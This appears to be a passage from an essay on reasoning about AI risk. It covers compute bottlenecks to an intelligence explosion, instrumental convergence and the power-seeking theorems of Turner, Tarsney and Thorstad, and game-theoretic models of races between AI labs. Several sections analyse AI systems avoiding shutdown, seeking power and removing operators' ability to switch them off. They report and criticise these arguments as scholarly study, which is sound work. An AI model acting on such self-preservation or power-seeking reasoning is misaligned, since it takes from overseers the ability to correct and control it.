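With computing power fixed, output has a ceiling only if *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, is below 1. With *σ* at 0.5 and a weight of 5 percent on computing power, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and output cannot exceed 20 times its starting level. So *σ* largely determines whether AI researchers could cause an explosion of progress without more chips.

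Some of the numbers in these models come from past economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula in which *σ* is 1. It estimates how strongly research effort responds to more cognitive labor from National Science Foundation data, in which labor accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. Under these assumptions, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor raises research effort about 126-fold. Without the data on human laboratories, we would have no reason to use 70 percent, and setting *σ* to 1 already assumes that research effort has no ceiling.

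*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) avoids this by estimating *σ* from advanced AI research itself. In its baseline model, computing power and labor are strong substitutes, so a loop of AI improving AI could speed up without many more chips. But experiments at the frontier need more computing power each year. In a second model that accounts for this, *σ* is about 0, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more computing power. Data from the same industry thus support opposite conclusions depending on the model, and the data on wages and research computing power are limited.

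Any estimate also assumes that *σ* stays the same while the amount of labor grows far beyond anything in the data. Nobody has established this, though it is the sort of fact Norton would ask for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives several reasons why better AI might become less able to speed up research, including shortages of human labor, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running the models. Each shortage could appear at a different point, so a single elasticity may not describe the whole process.

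### From limits on computation to limits on ability

We can infer a limit on ability from a limit on operations per second only if we know how many operations a task requires. We know this for the silent lock, but nobody has proved a minimum for most valuable work, and a better method can greatly reduce the number. Adding two ten-digit numbers by counting up one at a time can take almost ten billion steps, while adding them column by column takes about ten. Someone who knew only the counting method would wrongly conclude that a machine limited to a thousand steps could not do the sum.

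We also can't infer how far AI will get from its distance to a physical limit. Forethought estimates that more efficient chips could multiply the computing power of AI by about a million before reaching Landauer's limit. Building more chips, powered by sunlight reaching Earth, could multiply it by another 300,000 or so. These figures rest on physics and current energy use. But Forethought also allows for a trillionfold gain from better software, which it bases on comparing the training of future models with an estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning. The trillionfold figure depends on treating human learning as a model for AI and has no support without that comparison.

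Once a system exists, its operators can measure how much computation it uses and easily calculate how many copies a data center could run. If a system that could do an expert's job needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, Colossus 2 could run about a million copies, and a data center with the best chips of the present type could run more than 200 million on the same power. Before the system exists, forecasters have to estimate how much computation it will need, and they usually base the estimate on the human brain.

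## Reasoning from goals: optimization and power-seeking

Energy and computing power limit what an AI system can do. One well-known argument is meant to predict some of what it will do without knowing its goals. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. The same reasoning applies to a robot with the goal of proving theorems or planting trees.

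The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both expected an agent with unknown desires to seek survival, the preservation of its desires, self-improvement and resources. Bostrom also listed better technology. He called these goals convergent because achieving them would help an agent succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", final goals being things the agent wants for their own sake. He inferred that many intelligent agents were likely to pursue them, which is known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

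Bostrom combined the instrumental convergence thesis with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If he is right, an AI's intelligence gives us no reason to think it will want what we want, but we can still expect it to seek survival and resources. He argued that even an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove people who might get in its way.

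### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would be useful to them, and Gallow denies that this follows. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might well fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, advanced technology might help in principle, but stopping to develop it would delay the milk.

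Some people answer that getting resources would cost a superintelligent AI much less than it costs a person. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the AI's costs are low is assuming something about its desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent will usually get resources faster and fail less often, whatever it wants.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses "Goal Realization" for the claim that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" for the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. He argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that these agents will pursue such things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Money would help Thorstad with many of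 his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and expresses doubt that the existing accounts, such as raising the probability of success, can support the alarming conclusions.

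### Three outcomes and a random goal

A small example shows how anyone could get from ignorance about goals to a prediction. An AI system must choose whether to let its operators shut it down. Shutdown leads to outcome A. If it stays on, it can bring about either B or C. We represent how much it wants each outcome by a number, called its utility. Suppose the three utilities are 3, 2 and 1, but we have no idea which outcome has which. There are six possibilities:

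| Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shuts down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shuts down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stays on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stays on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stays on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stays on |

If all six are equally likely, two thirds of such systems stay on. The fraction is the same for any three different numbers if the utilities are exchangeable, meaning that swapping two outcomes doesn't change the probabilities. This assumption applies the principle of indifference to goals.

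The system doesn't have to be a perfect optimizer either. Suppose it picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 2. Two outcomes always qualify, and each of the three is equally likely to be picked overall, so the system still stays on two thirds of the time.

Gallow also imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random, and finds that it tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and prefer acts that give it more choices later. To see why it avoids chance, suppose one act is certain to bring about A, another is certain to bring about D, and a third is a coin flip between B and C. If the four utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coin flip is the best act only 29 percent of the time, while each of the others is best about 35 percent of the time. This is because the value of the coin flip is an average of two random numbers, which is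 less likely to be very high than a single random number.

He finds no general tendency toward survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Survival often gives an agent more choices later, as in the example, though this depends on the decision it faces. He concludes that the tendencies he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

Whether agents have reason to preserve their goals is also disputed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the usual argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions pursue the same one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that an agent that abandons a goal isn't neglecting a means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal. This shows that abandoning a goal need not be irrational. But an agent that still has the goal can have a reason not to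 press a button that it sees would change that goal.

### Turner's theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general versions of the shutdown example. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves through a finite set of states by choosing actions. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, which the agent collects each time it is in that state. The agent multiplies a reward *k* steps away by *γ*^*k*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1, so it cares more about the distant future when *γ* is close to 1. It always acts to maximize its total discounted reward.

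They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let *V*(*s*, *γ*) be the most reward that an agent can collect from state *s* onward. The power of *s* is then

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average is over randomly drawn reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

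Suppose the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single reward, 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it chooses the better one, and its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. With rewards spread this way, 2/3 is also the chance that the better of the two states has a higher reward than shutdown, as in the table.

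With other assumptions about rewards, the answers would change. Turner and colleagues therefore look at what happens when we reassign the same rewards among the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set an orbit. The six rows of the table are the orbit of the utilities 3, 2 and 1. Their first result is that if a state *s* offers all the options of another state *s*′ after we relabel some of the states, then

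POWER(*s*, *γ*) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER(*s*′, *γ*)

The subscript means that within any orbit, at least as many assignments give *s* the greater power as give it to *s*′. The proof swaps the labels to pair each assignment that gives *s*′ more power with one that gives *s* more, so the first kind can never outnumber the second. A second theorem shows that, under somewhat stricter conditions, choosing the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal.

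The shutdown result applies to agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For any given state, most assignments of rewards lead such an agent not to settle there if it could settle elsewhere. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so most assignments lead it to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the player's death leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible situations, so most scoring rules would favor staying alive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result for a small model in which the agent can end up in a room on the left, in a room on the right or shut down. In that model, at least three quarters of every orbit favors avoiding shutdown, instead of at least half.

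More power doesn't always make a choice more likely, as Turner acknowledged in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. Suppose students are equally likely to want each of three careers. College leads to two of them and trade school to the third, but a trade school graduate can still go to college afterward. Trade school gives students more power, because all three careers remain possible. But the two thirds who want a career that college leads to go straight there, since trade school would be a detour.

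The theorems apply to perfect decision-makers in finite worlds where nothing is hidden. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, and they conjectured that agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet understand formally when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others. These theorems are among the counting arguments that Turner now calls irrelevant.

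### Thorstad's Dreamland

The result about shutdown depends on treating shutdown as one state. Suppose instead that the system can shut down in any of four harmless ways, which lead to outcomes A1 to A4, or stay on and bring about B or C. If each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, a third of systems stay on, because only B and C require staying on. With *m* outcomes that require staying on and *k* ways of shutting down, the share that stay on is *m*/(*m* + *k*).

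Thorstad builds the same objection into Turner's model. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and Turner's theorem implies that most assignments of rewards lead the agent to go there.

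Thorstad thinks this leaves the argument's defenders with two bad options. If they accept the result, engineers could solve the problem by giving every system a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, they give up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

Defenders can make part of the argument more robust by pointing out that an ordinary shutdown doesn't let the system choose which state follows. Suppose shutdown leads to A1, A2, A3 or A4 with equal probability. If utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 73 percent of systems stay on, slightly more than before. So adding more outcomes doesn't make shutdown attractive unless the system can choose among them, as it can in Dreamland.

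Defenders can also accept Thorstad's second option. The goals that developers train into AI systems mostly concern the world outside the computer, and a system with such a goal has no reason to care which sheep it counts. This seems right, but it relies on information about what training produces, so defenders who use it are no longer reasoning from ignorance. Critics may then add their own information, such as that developers select systems for being helpful.

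The objection also shows how a list of states can contain a hidden analogy. We naturally count "switched off" as one state because a machine that is off is always useless to us, but physically a switched-off computer can be in an enormous number of states. If we set aside human interests, we have no reason to prefer one list to another, just as we had no reason to prefer lengths to volumes in van Fraassen's cube factory.

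### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues. His agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan it could follow gives every outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

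The agent's utilities are random, subject to three conditions. Swapping outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no range of possible utilities has a probability of zero, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread. A choice gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, and he defines "wider" in four ways:

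| Kind of power | X gives more power than Y if | Choosing between X and Y, a random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose X as Y |
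| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose X |

Budgets provide an example of interiority. Suppose that an agent with a small budget can raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 50 percent, leaving the other two equally likely. With a large budget, it can raise the probability to 75 percent. Whatever the agent wants, it will prefer the large budget unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes. In the shutdown example, staying on gives more power by permuted inclusion, because A is a relabeled B.

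The argument that an agent has reason to survive is stronger if it rests on which outcomes are open to the agent rather than on how many. Tarsney reasons that an agent that stays on can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed, by choosing to do nothing. In that case, surviving leaves open every outcome that destruction would, and usually others too.

This helps defenders answer the Dreamland objection. Suppose a system that stays on can still shut down later and reach the same outcome, and that it chooses at random when two options are equally good. With three possible outcomes, the two thirds of systems that prefer B or C stay on, along with half of the rest, which makes five sixths. With four ways of shutting down, one third of systems prefer B or C and half of the others also stay on, which makes two thirds. Adding harmless states lowers the share of systems that stay on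 but can't bring it down to half.

The argument assumes that shutdown later is as good as shutdown now. This assumption fails if a system specifically wants to obey the command, or if its operators react badly when it ignores the command. Tarsney admits that the argument relies on some idealization.

The results also imply that if one position gives more power by interiority than another, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful one. Similarly, an agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as it would have otherwise, so learning never reduces its options.

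### Why many choices have no ranking

In practice, an action that opens up some possibilities usually closes off others, so inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly. Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one in each pair a random agent would choose.

His proof compares two kinds of power, illustrated here with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

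| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes have utility 1, one has 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome has utility 1, three have 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while the other agent wants a better chance of the only outcome it likes. Both patterns are compatible, or nearly compatible, with Tarsney's conditions, and we can't tell which position a random agent will choose until we know how common each pattern is.

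Near-absolute power is the exception. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, including the one it likes best, so no other position could be better for it. Nobody is likely to have such power, but Tarsney shows that almost absolute power would be almost as attractive. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive if advanced AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much control. It would be much less predictive in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much control, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value, such as a quiet private life.

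Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would seek power when it would probably fail. The answer depends heavily on the utility the agent assigns to failure. Suppose an attempt to gain near-absolute power succeeds 10 percent of the time, and success gives the agent an outcome with a utility of about 1. If it doesn't try, it gets an outcome whose utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every agent gives failure a utility of 0, only 10 percent of agents make the attempt. But if the utility of failure is also random and evenly spread, 55 percent do. The lower figure relies on the commonsense belief that an AI that tries to seize power and fails will end up with the outcome it wants least. That belief is an assumption about the AI's goals, and random utilities give us no reason to make it.

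### Whether advanced AI will maximize expected utility

All of these results assume that the system maximizes something, except the one for agents that accept any good enough outcome. Coherence arguments are the main defense of this assumption. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to exchange a fruit for one it prefers. A trader can swap its cherry for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for a cherry, charging a cent each time. The system then has a cherry again and three cents less. An agent that maximizes expected utility never loses money this way. Yudkowsky and others argue that training penalizes such losses, so a sufficiently optimized system will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility.

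The trader example contains no hidden analogy because it depends only on the system's preferences. The step about training also requires that developers train systems in situations that punish these particular losses. If we believe this because competition eliminates firms or animals that waste resources, the argument depends on an analogy. Tarsney is skeptical of coherence arguments and points to recent criticism of them. A system can also avoid the loss without changing its preferences, by remembering which fruit it has already had and refusing to trade for it again.

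If utilities can attach to actions as well as outcomes, the assumption that a system maximizes utility rules out almost no behavior. A system that always obeys the shutdown command maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to obeying and 0 to everything else. Tarsney's results therefore apply only to systems that care about final outcomes. He considers that a system might dislike seeking power in itself, and answers that, if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power. That answer assumes we know nothing about the system's preferences, but developers who train a system not to seek power are trying to make the dislike more likely.

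*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function and no separate part of the mind that holds their values. An AI may be different, so this is evidence about AI only if we take living things as a model. But it shows that an agent can be intelligent without maximizing one thing, which refutes the claim that intelligence requires it.

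### Whether training resembles a random draw

Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. Turner and colleagues noted that counting every reassignment of rewards equally is a choice, and that AI designers usually try to specify good rewards. The theorems show what to expect if we know nothing about how a system got its goals, but we do know something about how AI systems get theirs.

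Thorstad builds on this point with an example in which he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. We can swap the numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have wanted to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of reassignments that favor crime without making him more likely to commit one. He calls this the motivational inertness of the theorems, since an agent acts on the values it has and not on reassigned versions of them.

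The point about counting holds without the example of Thorstad and the old lady. But Thorstad also says that a superintelligent AI would be no more likely than he is to be swayed by the number of terrible things it could do. He is using his own character as a model for the AI's, so the claim needs a different reason, such as evidence that training reliably gives AI systems concern for people.

People who expect seriously misaligned AI systems often cite cases where developers rewarded the wrong thing or a system learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and it ignored the chests when there were many keys. Russell imagines an AI that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumors so that it can test treatments. Thorstad described this task to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked whether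 it would infect people to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

He concludes that such mistakes are much less likely in systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge. This is a fair reply to people who treat an advanced AI as a more powerful version of the key collector. But one answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what the model will do when it has a task and the tools to carry it out. Observations of how current models behave are better evidence than theorems or thought experiments. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as holding only under certain conditions and tests it on saved versions of a language model.

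In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds what he calls the wise fool problem. Theorists imagine agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but that researchers can describe with simple models of learning, which leave little room for understanding why overpowering humanity would be wrong. Supporters of the orthogonality thesis would reply that an agent can understand a moral reason without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that they could argue this about AI but insists that they can't assume it. Similarly, he complains that if the theorems assume nothing about designers' choices, the most we can learn is that designers should use some judgment.

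### Whether power in the proofs means power over people

In Tarsney's proofs, "power" means having a wider range of lotteries to choose from. In the word's usual political sense, one person's gain is often another's loss, but Tarsney gives an example in which nobody loses. A group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Thorstad similarly points out that an agent could seek power in Turner's sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

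A reader who infers "most agents will try to rule us" from "most agents seek power" may be relying on a comparison with human rulers. Repairing the argument without that comparison requires showing that AI systems and people will want different things and that neither will defer to the other. Tarsney thinks power is then at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if others can't prevent it. People who can switch a system off can prevent a great deal. A system that wanted near-certain control over outcomes its operators opposed would therefore have to remove their ability to switch it off, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any historical case.

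The argument still doesn't show that the system would want that much control, or that it would get rid of humanity to have it. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a nation-state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. In the mathematics too, an agent whose utilities include even a modest concern for people may accept less power rather than harm them, depending on how much it cares and how much it would gain.

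## Reasoning from incentives: races between AI developers

We know far more about what AI developers want than about what an advanced AI would want. Developers are companies that lose revenue when a rival has a better product, and a catastrophe would ruin them along with everyone else. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can turn such facts into predictions without a historical precedent. The analyst specifies the players, their options, each player's payoff from every combination of choices, and what each player knows when choosing. She then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

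Suppose two AI labs share a market worth 100, and each can either race or pace itself. If both do the same, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. But each lab that races risks causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what a lab earns on average if the two labs' risks are independent.

| Risk from each racing lab | Both pace | It races alone | Both race | It paces while the other races |
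|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 72 | 40.5 | 18 |
| 40% | 50 | 48 | 18 | 12 |
| 70% | 50 | 24 | 4.5 | 6 |

At 10 percent, a lab earns more by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and earn 40.5 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had paced themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40 percent, a lab wants to race only if its rival does, so both could race or both could pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. At 70 percent, a lab does better by pacing whatever its rival does.

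People who say that nobody can risk slowing down usually assume that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing in these terms and rejects that case, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

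A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions, because skipping all of them adds only 1 to a team's score.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and suppose that neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose a safety level of 0.75, neither has a reason to change. A team that cut its level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which costs it 0.005. In general, the equilibrium safety level is

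*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster in this example is 25 percent.

Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by going just below 0.2. That would give it almost a 20 percent chance of success, which it prefers to letting its rival win. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4, where the second team could win only by giving up all precautions. Close races are the most dangerous, since a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 52 percent.

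Putting other numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues shows how the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know (with *µ* still at 1.5):

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing enmity between them always lowers it. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also raises the risk. In the two-team example, a team that knows its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. Even the most capable team is therefore no safer than a team that doesn't know its capability, and weak teams take large risks to keep up.

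Adding teams lowers the chance of disaster, instead of raising it, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. When *µ* = 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### Labs that can respond to each other

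Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Their equilibria fall into the same three ranges as the rows of the first table. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept level with safety. Racing then leaves both worse off if it brings a yearly risk of disaster above about 5 percent. Whether they hold back depends on how each expects the other to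 respond. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed, while the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety and waits for safety or its rival to catch up.

Information has the opposite effect here. If each firm can hide its latest model for some time, a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so pacing is harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds something similar when disaster risk is high relative to profits. Firms would then stop if and only if their rivals stop, but when they can't monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up.

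The difference arises because teams that choose once can use the news that a rival is close only as a reason to cut safety, while firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that the rival is keeping its side of an arrangement. AI developers choose repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to their situation. But they can also hide models for months. For example, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

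Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify such a race. Three labs go through a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

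| Gan's main scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | varies by lab | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs race because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and hopes to take the prize from the others. Together, these incentives mean that a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts risk by 33 times as much as the whole industry would require. A lab that holds back alone achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, all would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research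 added.

Some of these numbers are assumptions rather than results. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan chose the strength of the contest for the prize to make racing labs spend 50 percent on capability, so the model can't be evidence that labs race this fast. It is more useful for comparing options, such as one lab holding back and a rule for all labs, but these comparisons also depend on the assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

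### Where the inputs come from

The theorems in these papers are mathematics, so they would hold even if we rejected all historical analogies, but real labs may not have the payoffs they assume. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first advanced AI will be so powerful that whoever builds it wins. Anyone who believes this because the first country with an atomic bomb had an enormous advantage is relying on a hidden analogy. The assumption could be supported without that analogy if AI that improves AI would turn a small lead into a large one, but it is unsettled how much limits on computing power would slow that process.

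So far, no AI company has won a decisive prize by being first. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But none of those models could do AI research entirely by itself, so a decisive prize could still appear later. Firms can also race without one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no finish line, and they race at low risk because a more capable model earns more and a rival's better model costs them money.

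Nobody has measured enmity either. A value of 1 would mean that a company's leaders consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe of people who publicly endorse each other's safety proposals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study a commitment to share extremely large profits from AI, which would make a rival's victory less bad for the losers. The number of players is uncertain too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper also argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If so, racing also makes a race harder to stop, because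 secrecy undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Another assumption is that people behave as the equilibrium predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a game in which unsafe moves helped them catch up. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe move more often. This agrees with the finding that weak teams cut more corners. But using volunteers' choices in a game to predict what the directors of AI labs will do is itself a comparison with a case outside AI.

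The phrase "arms race" suggests answers to all these questions, because it implies two hostile states, a decisive weapon and no way to trust the other side. To check for a hidden analogy, we can set aside the Cold War and see whether we have some other reason to think that the United States and China must race. We can also consider a rival case, the eradication of smallpox, on which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together while they were building missiles.

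### Deterrence without the bomb

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explicitly compare AI competition to nuclear deterrence. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to seize a monopoly through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack. They argue that this threat could discourage such projects while avoiding a wider conflict, if states maintain it carefully.

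We can restate this without nuclear weapons. Suppose a state would gain 100 by finishing such a project and lose 20 if a rival wrecked it. The rival would lose 60 if the project succeeded and 30 by attacking, including the risk of retaliation. The rival attacks only if the attack's chance of success is above 1/2. The state gives up the project only if that chance is above 5/6. If the chance is between 1/2 and 5/6, the state starts the project and the rival attacks it, which is the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

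So the threat works only if sabotage is very likely to succeed, or if the payoffs differ a lot from these. The rival must also notice the project in time and be able to reach the machines. Large data centers are easy to see, which favors the proposal, but developers are making their systems harder to break into. By December 2026 Anthropic was training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic took these measures partly to prevent theft of its models, but they probably make sabotage harder too.

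The nuclear comparison makes this weakness easy to miss. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack and can be used to retaliate, while sabotage has to succeed before the project is finished. The belief that deterrence would be stable also rests on a single case, which is the n=1 problem again. Without the comparison, the argument is only that states have a reason to avoid sudden bids for dominance if they can see one another's projects and reliably disable them.

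### What developers did in 2026

Developers' conduct counts as evidence under moderate rejection, and 2026 provided a lot of it. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The first row of the two-lab table predicts this, since a lab in that position loses by pacing alone.

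In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement asks only for the ability to slow down, and that some signatories doubt that using it would be wise. Still, the statement shows that many people inside the labs see their situation as much like the one in the models.

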